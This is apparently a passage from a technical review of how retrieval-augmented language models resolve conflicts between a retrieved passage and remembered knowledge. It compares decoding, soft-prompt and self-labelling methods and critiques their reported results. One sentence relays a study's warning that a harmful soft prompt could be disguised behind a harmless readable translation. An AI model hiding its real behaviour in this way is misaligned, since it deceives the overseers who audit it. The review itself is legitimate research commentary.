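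This count doesn't measure fluency. In one published example at α = 0, Llama-3-8B read a passage that placed the Habsburg capital in Montreal. Its reply mentions Montreal, so it would count as a success, but it also contains "Dynastyczal" and "Pragma". The formula makes such errors likely because at α = 0 it ranks tokens only by how much the passage raised their probability, which can favor odd fragments. CK-PLUG considers only the top candidates under either term, but a fragment can be a top candidate under the second term.

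The rule for flagging tokens also needs checking before anyone reuses it. An appendix to the 2025 preprint replaces the cutoff of zero with a stricter one. It flags a token if Confidence Gain is below ε times the entropy with the passage, where ε is −1, −2 or −3 depending on the model. No token can meet this condition. With ε = −1, for example, the entropy without the passage would have to be negative, which is impossible. The intended cutoff may be ε times the entropy *without* the passage, so that ε = −1 requires entropy to more than double. The rise from 0.88 to 1.08 in the bridge example would then not count as a conflict.

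CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, using the entropy with the passage divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. The less certain the model is after reading the passage, the more it relies on memory. With ordinary Wikipedia passages, this raised the score in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, but only two of the gains exceeded 2.5 points. The largest gain was 6.4 points, for Llama-2-7B on fact-checking.

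### FIDES: a different strength for each token

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, keep CAD's formula but compute a separate α for each token from three signals. Opposition measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between the runs with and without the passage. Shift measures how far apart the hidden states of the two runs are, averaged over all layers. Noise uses only the run with the passage and compares the prediction that can be read from the middle layer with the final one. FIDES rescales Shift and Noise, limits them to the range from 0 to 1, and combines the three:

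$$\alpha_t=\max\big(0.1,\;1.5\,(0.5\,\text{Opposition}+0.3\,\text{Shift}+0.2\,\text{Noise})\big)$$

Opposition detects the confident switch that Confidence Gain misses. In the example above, where the passage raises the probability of 1937 from 0.05 to 0.97, Opposition is about 0.53 out of a maximum of 0.69.

In the main test, models read passages with false answers, and the score was the share of replies that matched the passage. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B scored 70.2% without intervention, 81.6% with CAD, 84.2% with AdaCAD (a method that sets one α per reply) and 88.2% with FIDES. Yu and colleagues report that FIDES scored highest in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. FIDES also intervened more strongly on answer tokens, where α averaged 0.84, than on function words such as "the", where it averaged 0.25.

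FIDES can only push the answer towards the passage, because α can't fall below 0.1. One test passage wrongly claims that helium has atomic number 1, and a model succeeds by repeating this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can faithfully follow wrong evidence, and they don't claim that it guarantees correct answers.

FIDES also helped when the passages were correct, raising Llama-3-8B's score from 82% to 91%, while CAD lowered it to 79%. But CAD used a fixed α of 1.5, whereas FIDES averaged about 0.5, so CAD might have scored higher with a lower α.

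Two inconsistencies make the size of FIDES's advantage uncertain. The paper reports exact matches both on questions with a passage and on all questions. The two figures should be equal on a test set in which every question has a passage, but the paper gives 87.65% and 42.88%. The paper also reports an average α of 0.84 on answer tokens, but with its averages for Opposition and Shift, the formula gives at most 0.77, even if Noise is at its maximum on every token. Neither problem shows that the method fails, but someone would have to rerun the code to find out how well it works.

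### Letting the instruction set the direction

Jin and colleagues' method, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), combines instructions with score adjustments. It runs a context branch and a memory branch alongside the user's original prompt. The context branch receives the snippet of the passage that best matches the question, with an instruction to follow it. The memory branch receives only the question, in three differently worded prompts, and IGD averages their results.

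Each branch first drafts a short answer. An answer-level filter then uses the memory draft as the final answer if all of these conditions hold:

- The memory draft and the context draft are different answers.
- The drafts from the three memory prompts largely agree.
- The memory branch finds its own draft at least three times as probable as the context draft, after correcting for length.
- The original prompt doesn't make the context draft more probable than the memory draft.

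The last condition keeps the filter from overriding the user's instruction. If the user asked for an answer from the document, the original prompt should favor the document's answer, so the filter does nothing.

In all other cases, IGD writes the answer token by token and adjusts the probabilities from the original prompt:

$$p_{\text{final}}\propto p_{\text{user}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}}{p_{\text{memory}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

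A positive λ favors the context, a negative λ favors memory, and λ stays at 0 while the two branches roughly agree. The sign of λ depends on the instruction and on how confident each branch is. Under the sceptical instruction, IGD favors the context only if the context branch is more than 2.3 times as confident as the memory branch. Under the instruction to follow the context, it favors memory only if the memory branch is more than nine times as confident as the context branch. IGD also weakens the adjustment if the snippet poorly supports the context draft or if the memory drafts disagree.

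The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct answer on three sets of questions with false passages. The last two columns both use the sceptical instruction:

| Dataset | No passage | Instruction only | Instruction and IGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictBank | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
| NQ-Swap | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% |
| CounterFact | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% |

When the instruction was to follow the context, IGD made the same model give the passage's answer more often on ConflictBank (from 84.4% to 89.2%) and NQ-Swap (from 63% to 81%), while CounterFact was already at 100%. The same method can therefore push either way. (The paper says each dataset has 500 questions, but every NQ-Swap percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200. The 77% would then be uncertain by about 6 points either way.)

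The filter and the token adjustments both improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 73.7% correct answers on these datasets with the full method, 63.0% without the filter, 52.8% without the token adjustments, and 30% with the instruction alone. It averaged 54.5% with one memory prompt instead of three.

Pushing a model away from a false answer doesn't always lead it to the true one. Across all five models, the share of replies that repeated the false answer fell from 57.9% to 22.5%, and the share that were correct rose from 25.8% to 58.3%. The share that gave another answer or none rose from 16.3% to 19.2%.

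Under the sceptical instruction, IGD lowered accuracy with correct passages in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 3.6 points on average. It raised accuracy with false passages by 33.8 points on average. If these averages carried over to real use, IGD would improve overall accuracy only if at least one passage in ten were false in this way. If one in fifty were, overall accuracy would gain about 0.7 points from the false passages and lose about 3.5 from the others. Developers would do better to reserve the sceptical instruction for sources that are often wrong.

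In GuarantRAG, a model writes one answer from memory alone, and a version of it trained to prefer the documents over that answer writes another. The system then merges the two token by token, to combine the reasoning of the first with the facts of the second. In *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report accuracy gains of up to 12.1% over other RAG methods.

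### What a developer could log

With a plain instruction, the developer can log only the prompt, which doesn't show whether the model followed it. All the other methods run the model with and without the passage, so they can record how probable each chosen token was in both runs. CK-PLUG can also log which tokens it flagged, FIDES can log its three signals and α for each token, and IGD can log its drafts, the filter's decision and λ. GuarantRAG produces a complete memory-only answer that a person can read next to the final one.

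IGD's filter gives the clearest evidence of where an answer came from. When it uses the memory draft, the answer must come from memory, because the model wrote that draft without the passage. A negative λ is weaker evidence, because it shows that IGD pushed towards memory but not that the push changed the token. The developer can check whether it did by comparing the chosen token with the top-ranked token under the original prompt, which IGD has already computed.

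The snippet given to IGD's context branch may not be a good guide to the answer, even though it seems a natural explanation to show users. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of simple word matching to select the snippets, the share of correct snippets rose from 79% to 87% on questions with false passages and from 83% to 99% on the others, but the model's answers became slightly less accurate.

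Token-level signals can also misrepresent a whole answer. One of FIDES's test passages falsely names Sir Anthony Eden, rather than Winston Churchill, as British prime minister in 1953. When the model writes "Anthony", its predictions with and without the passage differ. But both runs include the words already written, so after "Anthony" the model would probably continue with "Eden" even without the passage. The second token then shows hardly any conflict, although the whole name came from the passage, and an average over both tokens would understate the passage's role.

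Log-probabilities avoid this problem because they add up. For an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$,

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid q,c)}{p(a\mid q)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p(a_t\mid q,c,a_{<t})}{p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})}$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. The left side is the with-and-without comparison for the whole answer. "Anthony" contributes almost all of the total and "Eden" almost none, but the total is right. Confidence Gain, the FIDES signals and the adjustment strengths don't add up to the passage's effect in this way, so a developer who wants to explain a whole answer should log the two probabilities as well.

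Written reasoning makes this harder. If a model first writes "the passage gives 1937" and then answers 1937, the run without the passage also includes that sentence and may assign 1937 just as high a probability. The passage's influence then appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding up the log-probabilities over the whole reply would capture that influence, but the total would also include differences in wording unrelated to the date. A cleaner check is to generate the whole reply again, reasoning included, without the passage.

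## Can conflict signals be fed to the model through a soft prompt?

Decoding methods such as CAD and FIDES correct the model's scores as it generates text. A developer could instead check for a conflict beforehand and include the result in the model's input.

A conflict signal could be given to the model as a sentence such as "this passage may be unreliable", but researchers have also used soft prompts. For each token it reads, a language model first looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. A soft prompt consists of extra lists of the same length that don't correspond to any token. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's answers and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

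### TCR: three scores and a soft prompt

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, describe a system called TCR (Transparent Conflict Resolution), which they say makes the choice between memory and context "observable and controllable". For each question, TCR calculates how well the passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how well the model can answer the question from memory alone (self-answerability).

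The topic and consistency scores come from two encoders, models that turn texts into vectors that can be compared by cosine similarity. Ordinary encoders are poor at detecting contradictions, because contradictory sentences such as "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937" can share a topic and almost all their words. When Ye and colleagues tested a small encoder on 5,000 facts from Wikidata, a database of simple factual statements, paraphrases and contradictions ended up in the same cluster. They therefore trained one encoder for topics and another for facts.

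The training data gave each statement a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement. For the bridge, the encoders should learn these distances:

| Compared with "The bridge opened in 1932" | Topic encoder | Fact encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "1932 was the year the bridge opened" | Close | Close |
| "The bridge opened in 1937" | Close | Far |
| "Penguins eat fish" | Far | Far |

This is called contrastive training. For the fact encoder, it uses the fraction

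$$\frac{e^{s_{\text{para}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{para}}/\tau}+e^{s_{\text{conf}}/\tau}+e^{s_{\text{irr}}/\tau}}$$

where the three values of $s$ are the original statement's similarities to the paraphrase, the contradiction and the unrelated statement, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the fraction reacts to differences between them. With similarities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 and $\tau=0.1$, the fraction is 0.62. If training lowers the contradiction's similarity to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.997. The topic encoder uses the same fraction with the contradiction added to the top, so that it learns to keep contradictions close. (The paper gives the fraction itself as the loss, which training would make as small as possible. The usual loss is its negative logarithm, and the code presumably uses that.)

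Self-answerability comes from the model that will write the answer, and it depends only on the question. A small network then converts the three scores into vectors the size of word embeddings. The model reads 20 trained soft tokens, then these signal vectors, then the ordinary prompt:

$$x'=[\,e_{\text{soft}},\;e_{\text{signal}},\;x\,]$$

The soft tokens are the same for every question, whereas the signal vectors change with the scores.

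During training, TCR gives more weight to scores that are good at predicting conflicts. For each score $i$, it computes a signal-to-noise ratio from the true label $y$ (conflict or no conflict) and the prediction $\hat y_i$ made from that score alone, and then converts the ratios into weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{SNR}_i=\frac{\text{Var}(\hat y_i)}{\text{Var}(y-\hat y_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\text{SNR}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{SNR}_j}}$$

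Ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0 would give weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Self-answerability probably has a low ratio, because TCR computes it without the passage. It can at most indicate whether the model has an answer that the passage could contradict. But a score that detects conflicts poorly may still help resolve them, so this weighting could undervalue self-answerability.

### What the scores detect

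Ye and colleagues compared TCR with a plain prompt and with several earlier methods, including IRCAN, which strengthens neurons that respond to context, and RAAT, which trains a model on noisy passages. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Best earlier method | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection, F1 | 71.2 | 79.1 (IRCAN) | 84.3 |
| Points of accuracy lost with 30% distractors | 18.4 | 9.5 (RAAT) | 7.2 |
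| Biomedical questions, F1 | 46.7 | 52.1 (IRCAN) | 55.8 |
| Financial questions, F1 | 44.1 | 48.9 (IRCAN) | 52.7 |

The detection test and the encoders' training data both use facts from Wikidata, so TCR's score of 84.3 is probably higher than it would be on ordinary web pages. The paper's error analysis also contradicts its detection rule, which flags a conflict only when the topic score is above 0.65 and the consistency score is below 0.40. The analysis places a band of false alarms near a consistency score of 0.45, where the rule can't flag a conflict.

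TCR's scores roughly match human judgement. On 300 queries labelled by people, the conflict score had an average correlation of 0.69 with the labels, where 1 would be perfect. People can therefore interpret the score to some extent, although Ye and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three scores into one.

A bigger problem is that the consistency score doesn't compare the passage with the model's memory. TCR applies the fact encoder only to the question and the passage. "When did the bridge open?" doesn't mention a year, so the encoder has nothing to compare with the passage's 1937. The comparison would make more sense in fact-checking, where the input is a claim such as "The bridge opened in 1932", but it would then detect a conflict between the claim and the passage, still leaving out the model's memory.

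Suppose two assistants read a passage that gives the year as 1937. From memory, one would answer 1932 and the other 1937. The passage contradicts only the first assistant, but both get the same topic and consistency scores because those scores don't depend on the assistant. The self-answerability score does, but it only estimates whether the assistant knows the year, not which year it would give. So none of the three scores can represent the conflict between 1932 in memory and 1937 in the passage. TCR may still improve answers by making the model rely more on memory when it is likely to know the answer, but that is different from detecting a knowledge conflict.

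### A headline figure that doesn't match the results

Ye and colleagues claim that TCR reduces "misleading-context overrides", presumably cases in which a false passage displaces a correct memory, by 29.3 percentage points. They also report a measure called MCOR, which seems to be the rate of these overrides, and label it "lower is better". On ConflictTQA, a set of trivia questions with correct, irrelevant or conflicting passages, Llama-3-8B has an MCOR of 19.5 with a plain prompt and 61.9 with TCR. If the label is right, TCR makes overrides about three times as common on this dataset.

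The label is more likely to be wrong. The results table marks TCR's 61.9 as the second-best value, and the paper treats a drop in MCOR as harmful when describing the results without self-answerability. MCOR may therefore measure how often a model resists a misleading passage. But the paper also says that TCR combined with CD², a decoding method, has the lowest MCOR, although its 63.2 is the highest value in that column. Ye and colleagues never define MCOR, so the paper doesn't settle the question.

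Reversing the label doesn't explain the claimed improvement of 29.3 points either. TCR's MCOR differs from the plain prompt's by 36.6 to 43.0 points across the six combinations of model and dataset. Ye and colleagues also claim a gain of 21.4 points in "knowledge-gap recovery", but their table shows gains of 26.0 to 28.1. They repeat both claims in the abstract on the conference's website.

A third of these results come from a model listed in the paper as Llama-3-13B. Meta released a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, but no Llama 3 model of that size. The name could be a mistake or refer to an unofficial model, but nobody can repeat the experiment without knowing which model it was.

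The results on real search questions are easier to interpret. With the top Google result as the passage, TCR answered 54.8% correctly with Llama-3-8B and 53.7% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 51.2% and 50.3% for the best competing methods. Ye and colleagues don't give a plain prompt's score on this test, so we can't tell how much the soft prompt improves on just giving the model the page.

### Does the model use the scores?

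The best evidence that self-answerability is related to which source a model relies on is the flip rate, or how often the model replaces its remembered answer with the passage's. In TCR, the flip rate was about 42% when self-answerability was below 0.3 and 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues turn this into a rule of trusting memory when self-answerability is above 0.7 and examining the context otherwise.

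This pattern could exist without TCR. In ClashEval, models with no soft prompt also followed passages less often when they were more confident in their own answers. To find out what TCR adds, researchers would have to measure the same model's flip rate on the same questions without the soft prompt.

The results also do not establish a threshold at 0.7. Ye and colleagues divided the questions into three groups, and a flip rate that fell gradually could produce the same three averages. The rule could be harmful for facts that change, such as the bridge's toll, because it would keep a high-confidence but outdated memory.

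A developer could test this directly by keeping the question and the passage fixed, raising the self-answerability score by hand from 0.1 to 0.9, and measuring the log-odds of 1932 over 1937. If the log-odds rise steadily, the score is a working control. The test requires no further training, because the score is just a number that goes into a small network. Ye and colleagues don't report this test, so the claim that TCR is controllable lacks its most obvious evidence.

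Removing self-answerability from the system lowered the MCOR and recovery scores by about 18 and 26 points. Removing the component that integrates the signals lowered them by about 55 and 53 points, which would leave the model far below the plain prompt on both measures. This is strange, because a model that merely lacked conflict signals should do about as well as the plain prompt. Removing this component probably disrupted something else as well.

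Soft tokens can also improve answers without any conflict signal. In *One Token Can Help!*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) placed up to 50 trained soft tokens between the retrieved passages and the question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 29.0% with a written prompt to 42.4% with soft tokens. They also rose without passages, from 13.4% to 18.8%, so some of the gain did not come from using evidence. Across 12 datasets, exact matches rose by over 43% in relative terms but word overlap with the reference by only 17%, which suggests the models also learned to write answers in the expected form.

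TCR's 20 soft tokens could have similar effects. One control would be to give the model the scores from a different, randomly chosen question. If its answers stayed just as accurate, the scores themselves would be contributing little to its accuracy.

The paper also plots the scores over the first 20 steps of each answer. In cases that TCR corrected, the consistency score rose and passed self-answerability by step 7. But the formulas use only the question and the passage, which don't change while the model writes, so the plotted scores must come from another calculation that the paper doesn't give. Ye and colleagues say that success is predictable in 70% of cases if consistency passes self-answerability before step 10. This is hard to judge without knowing how often the model succeeds anyway.

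### CARE: a passage compressed into vectors

*Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARE, a system that uses a second copy of the language model, with a small trained add-on, to read the question and the passage and compress them into 16 vectors. The original model then answers from the question and these vectors. CARE produces no separate scores. The vectors should convey both what the passage contains and how far to rely on it, which is why the researchers call the second copy a context assessor.

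The assessor first learned to compress 2 million Wikipedia passages into vectors from which the unchanged model could reconstruct the text. Choi and colleagues then trained it on Natural Questions. If the model answered a question wrongly without help, they supplied a passage that contained the answer. If it answered correctly, they supplied a passage on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The assessor had to produce vectors that led the model to the right answer in both cases.

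These are the average scores over five datasets, which cover short questions, longer answers and fact-checking:

| Model | No passage | Passage as text | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 44.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |

The average gain of 5.0% in the abstract is relative. The absolute gains are 2.2 to 2.9 points. CARE helped most where retrieved passages lowered accuracy. On WebQuestions, Llama scored 46.5% without a passage, 37.7% with one, and 44.5% with a passage and CARE. CARE leaves the answering model unchanged. When Choi and colleagues instead trained Llama itself on similar examples, it did slightly better than CARE on Natural Questions but scored only 30.5% on the fact-checking task, compared with 68.6% for CARE.

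The training data leave it unclear what the assessor learned. They paired every question the model could answer with a bad passage and every question it couldn't answer with a good one. An assessor could therefore learn to discount the passage whenever the question looked familiar, without checking the passage's content. For the bridge, it would discount a passage that correctly gave 1932 just as much as one that gave 1937. This would hardly reduce accuracy, because the model can already answer the question, but the vectors could not then be read as a judgement of the passage.

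When Choi and colleagues chose at random which questions got good and bad passages, accuracy on their validation questions fell only slightly, from 43.8% to 43.1%. The shortcut wasn't available in that version, so CARE can do nearly as well without it. The random version kept slightly more of the answers that were right without a passage (79.2% instead of 76.6%) and corrected slightly fewer of the others (26.9% instead of 29.1%).

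The vectors seem to contain some information about whether a passage is useful. In a two-dimensional plot of 100 passages, those that contained the answer were clearly separate from those that didn't. CARE doesn't turn this information into a score, though a developer could perhaps train a probe on the vectors to do so. The 16 vectors it outputs mix what the passage contains with how much to trust it.

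### Tagging the conflicting sentences

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, which signals conflicts with tags in the text itself rather than with a vector. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved passage into short statements, and an encoder keeps those most similar to the question. The answering model then reads each statement separately, and a probe uses the model's hidden state to predict whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. If so, ProbeRAG puts a tag before and after the statement. ProbeRAG also trains the model to pay more attention to the tagged words.

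This probe has an advantage over TCR's consistency score because it reads the hidden states of the model that will answer. Two assistants that had learned different opening dates for the bridge could therefore produce different tags. But the probe was trained on MQuAKE, a dataset of true facts and altered versions of them, with the true facts labelled as aligned and the altered ones as conflicting. Those labels don't depend on what a particular model has learned, so 1937 would count as a conflict in training even for a model that never learned when the bridge opened. The probe may therefore be partly detecting statements that seem false or unusual. Its accuracy was 97–98% on MQuAKE and 80–89% on three other benchmarks, depending on the model.

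ProbeRAG uses the tags only to make the model rely more on the passage. If the probe detects that the misprinted 1937 contradicts the model's memory, the training makes the model more likely to answer 1937. The tests count the passage's answer as correct. On the ConFiQA questions with several altered facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the expected answer 22.5% of the time with the ordinary passage and 87.7% with ProbeRAG.

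Most of this gain doesn't depend on the probe. Without it, the system still scored 79.3%, and the researchers had trained the model on other ConFiQA questions. The tags made a bigger difference on FaithEval, whose conflicts arise from chains of reasoning. In what appears to be a test on FaithEval with Llama, the researchers varied the quality of the probe and measured how well the words of the answers matched the reference:

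| Probe | Accuracy of the probe | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 |
| Random | 49.6% | 60.3 |
| Weak | 56.4% | 65.7 |
| Standard | 86.7% | 74.4 |
| Strong | 87.4% | 76.3 |

Accurate tags helped but random ones didn't, so the benefit depends on which statements carry the tags. TCR lacks this kind of test, which changes the signal and measures the effect on the answers. The test also shows the risk of using a weak probe, since ProbeRAG with one scored slightly below the unmodified model's 66.9 on the same benchmark.

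A developer can check whether a tag affected a particular answer by deleting the tag around the 1937 statement and running the model again. A user could also understand the tag if the assistant displayed it, for example by highlighting the sentence that disagrees with what the model learned.

### Why trained vectors are hard to read

Replacing each vector in a soft prompt with the word whose embedding is nearest can give a misleading translation, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. This is the obvious way to try to read a soft prompt, because its vectors have the same form as word embeddings.

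They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2, an early language model, and added a second goal that had nothing to do with the task:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{task loss}+\gamma\cdot\text{distance from a chosen text}$$

The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. With a small value of $\gamma$, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% or more on four of the five tasks, and by 86% on the other. Accuracy typically fell by about 2% or less. One soft prompt that classified the sentiment of film reviews translated into a line of code for limiting a number to a range. Prompts that translated into a correct description of their task worked no better than the others.

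This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word, so a vector can change slightly without changing the translation. A deep network can turn these small changes into completely different behaviour. The problem was worse in larger models. Making the prompt translate to an unrelated text reduced accuracy on one task by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model and by only 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could hide a harmful soft prompt behind a harmless translation. For TCR, a translation such as "trust the passage less" would not be evidence that the soft tokens have that effect.

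Training a prompt to be readable doesn't solve the problem either. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) require a translation to be faithful, meaning that it has the same effect as the vectors, and understandable to a person. They tested the trade-off with RLPrompt, which guarantees faithfulness by searching for a prompt made of real words. A five-word prompt for film reviews reached 81% accuracy but read "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". When they also rewarded more natural text, accuracy fell to 71% and the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is hardly clearer. They found this trade-off using a small model and prompts made of words. They didn't test it for vectors because PEZ, the method they tried, did no better than having no prompt.

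A more promising approach is to have the model describe the soft prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) record the hidden states that a soft prompt produces and insert them into another prompt, which contains examples of task descriptions and a gap for the model to fill with a new one. Their method, InSPEcT, often identified the task, such as sorting news into world, sports, business and technology. Its descriptions were usually better when the soft prompt worked better.

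Using InSPEcT, Ramati and colleagues also found that some soft prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another relied on words, such as "outside", that happened to be common with one answer in the training data. When these words appeared in InSPEcT's descriptions, the model's predictions tended to be biased towards that answer. This is a correlation, so they suggest a causal test for future work: edit a description, convert it back into a soft prompt, and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

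Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B to write the descriptions. They created thousands of small classification tasks, trained a soft prompt for each one, and trained this translator model to name the task's categories. On new tasks of this kind, it named 80% of the categories, while InSPEcT named none. They trained a second translator on several hundred language tasks that were more varied.

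Kongsomjit and colleagues then tested faithfulness more directly by using the translations as ordinary prompts. On average, the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The loss may be partly because the translator was trained on descriptions of the tasks, not of the soft prompts. If a soft prompt also encoded a shortcut or a bias, nothing in the training data would have taught the translator to describe it.

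Even a perfect translator of this kind would be of limited use for the bridge question. InSPEcT and the 2026 translator describe a task from a soft prompt that is the same for every input. TCR's 20 soft tokens are also the same for every input, so their translation might be something like "answer briefly and check the passage", which can't explain why the assistant answered 1937. Translating TCR's signal vectors or CARE's 16 vectors is a different problem, because these change from one question to the next and a translation would have to describe how the model should treat one passage.

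### What a developer can observe

A developer can log TCR's three scores or ProbeRAG's tags and show them to a user. The trained vectors are observable only as saved numbers. In TCR, a small network turns the scores into vectors, so a log might show a self-answerability of 0.8 but not how the network and the soft tokens used it.

A developer can still measure what the vectors do by running the model with and without them. In the original bridge example, 1937 leads 1932 by 1.03 in log-odds when the passage is present. If adding TCR's soft tokens and signal vectors changed this to −1.5, they would have shifted the log-odds by about 2.5 towards the remembered answer. The developer could then remove only the signal vectors to see how much of the shift came from the scores. But the model learned to answer with both parts present, so removing one may also disturb it in other ways.

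This comparison is less informative for CARE, because its vectors replace the passage, so removing them also removes the evidence. Comparing the vectors with the original text doesn't isolate the effect of the assessor's judgement either. If the assistant answers 1937 from the text but 1932 from the vectors, the assessor may have discounted the passage, or the date may have been lost in compression. The developer could have the model reconstruct the passage from the vectors, a task from the first stage of its training. A reconstruction that includes 1937 would show that the date survived, but one without it would be ambiguous, because the later training didn't require the vectors to remain good for reconstruction.

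## Can a model report its own choice in words?

A soft prompt gives the model a signal in a form that people can't read. A model can also write down its decisions, as short labels or as sentences of reasoning. Users can read this text without access to the weights, but it may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

### Labels between the sentences

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to write such labels as it goes along. The labels are extra tokens, called reflection tokens, that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary:

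| Label | What it states | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether documents would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, keep using the last passage |
| Relevance | Whether a passage is useful for the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage supports the sentence | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is helpful | 1 to 5 |

GPT-4 first produced several thousand examples of each kind of label, and a smaller model, the critic, was trained to reproduce those labels. The critic then labelled about 150,000 training texts, and the final model learned to predict the text and the labels together. The critic's labels matched GPT-4's about 94% of the time for retrieval and support, 80% for relevance and 74% for usefulness.

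Software acts on the labels, so a developer can use them as controls. The system searches when "yes" has a large enough share of the probability:

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}>\delta$$

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks, so the system would search even if the model gave "no" almost four times the probability of "yes". Raising δ reduced the number of searches but also lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell more on PopQA's questions about obscure subjects than on PubHealth, a set of health claims to verify.

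After a search, the model writes one candidate sentence for each passage, and the system ranks the candidates:

$$\text{score}=p(\text{sentence})+w_{\text{rel}}s_{\text{rel}}+w_{\text{sup}}s_{\text{sup}}+w_{\text{use}}s_{\text{use}}$$

Each $s$ comes from the probabilities of a label's values. For support, it is the probability of "fully" plus half that of "partially". The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. Suppose one passage gives the bridge's opening year as 1937, while another describes the bridge without a date, so the model fills in 1932 from memory:

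| Candidate | Probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score | Score without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 2.15 | 1.30 |
| 1932 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.50 |

The selected answer is 1937 with the default weights but changes to 1932 when the support weight is 0. The support weight therefore controls how much the model relies on passages rather than memory, and it favours a supported sentence even if the passage contains a misprint. In tests on long answers, raising the support weight made citations more accurate but the writing less fluent.

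The labels are less useful as explanations. The model writes the support label after the sentence, and the label shows only whether the passage agrees with the sentence, not whether the passage caused the model to write it. The retrieval label also doesn't show whether the model could have answered without documents. GPT-4 judged whether documents would improve a response without considering what this particular model knew, so questions about a famous bridge and an obscure one could easily get the same label.

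Asai and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers that did not appear in the retrieved passages. This share was 2% for Self-RAG and 15–20% for models without this training. Those 2% probably came from memory, but the other 98% could have come from either memory or the passages.

### One answer from each source

A more direct report would be "the passage gives 1937, but from memory I would say 1932". In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 11 billion parameters to give two answers like this. They made several versions of each training question: with the original passage, the same passage with another name in place of the answer, no passage, and a random passage. The correct answer from memory was the same in every version, while the correct answer from the passage was whatever the passage gave, or "unanswerable" if the passage was missing or random.

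On 1,365 test questions with a replaced answer, the model's two answers were identical in only 18% of cases. This rose to 92% when training left out examples with missing or random passages, and to almost 100% when it left out those with replaced answers. So a model can fill in two labelled fields without separating the sources.

Even the best version did not fully separate them. An answer from memory shouldn't depend on the passage, so its accuracy should stay the same whichever passage the model sees:

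| Passage | "Memory" answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| Random | 30.2% |
| Answer replaced | 44.7% |
| Original | 74.9% |

Training partly explains the last row. The two answers were always the same when the passage was the original one, so the model could learn to copy. But the passages in the third row no longer contained the right answer. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model used hints in the rest of the text. For example, one question was who the guy on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* is. With a passage about Jonathan Cheban, the model's "memory" answer was Scott Disick. When the researchers changed the name in the passage to Jason Momoa, the "memory" answer changed to Kanye West.

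A developer who wants to know what the model would answer from memory should therefore ask in a separate run, without the passage. Even then, the answer can depend more on recent extra training than on general knowledge. When Aharoni and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had not appeared in that training, accuracy without a passage fell from 31.1% to 7.4%.

### Decisions to search

Search agents are models that can call a search tool as often as they choose. These calls are a newer counterpart to Self-RAG's retrieval label. A log records every call, so the decision to search is visible, but it may still be a poor one.

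Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it, but they declined to answer only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. When o4-mini was allowed to search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined kept falling. Six models that first had to judge in writing whether a question was answerable declined 61.5% of the unanswerable ones instead of 50.2%, and their accuracy on the rest fell by 1.5 points.

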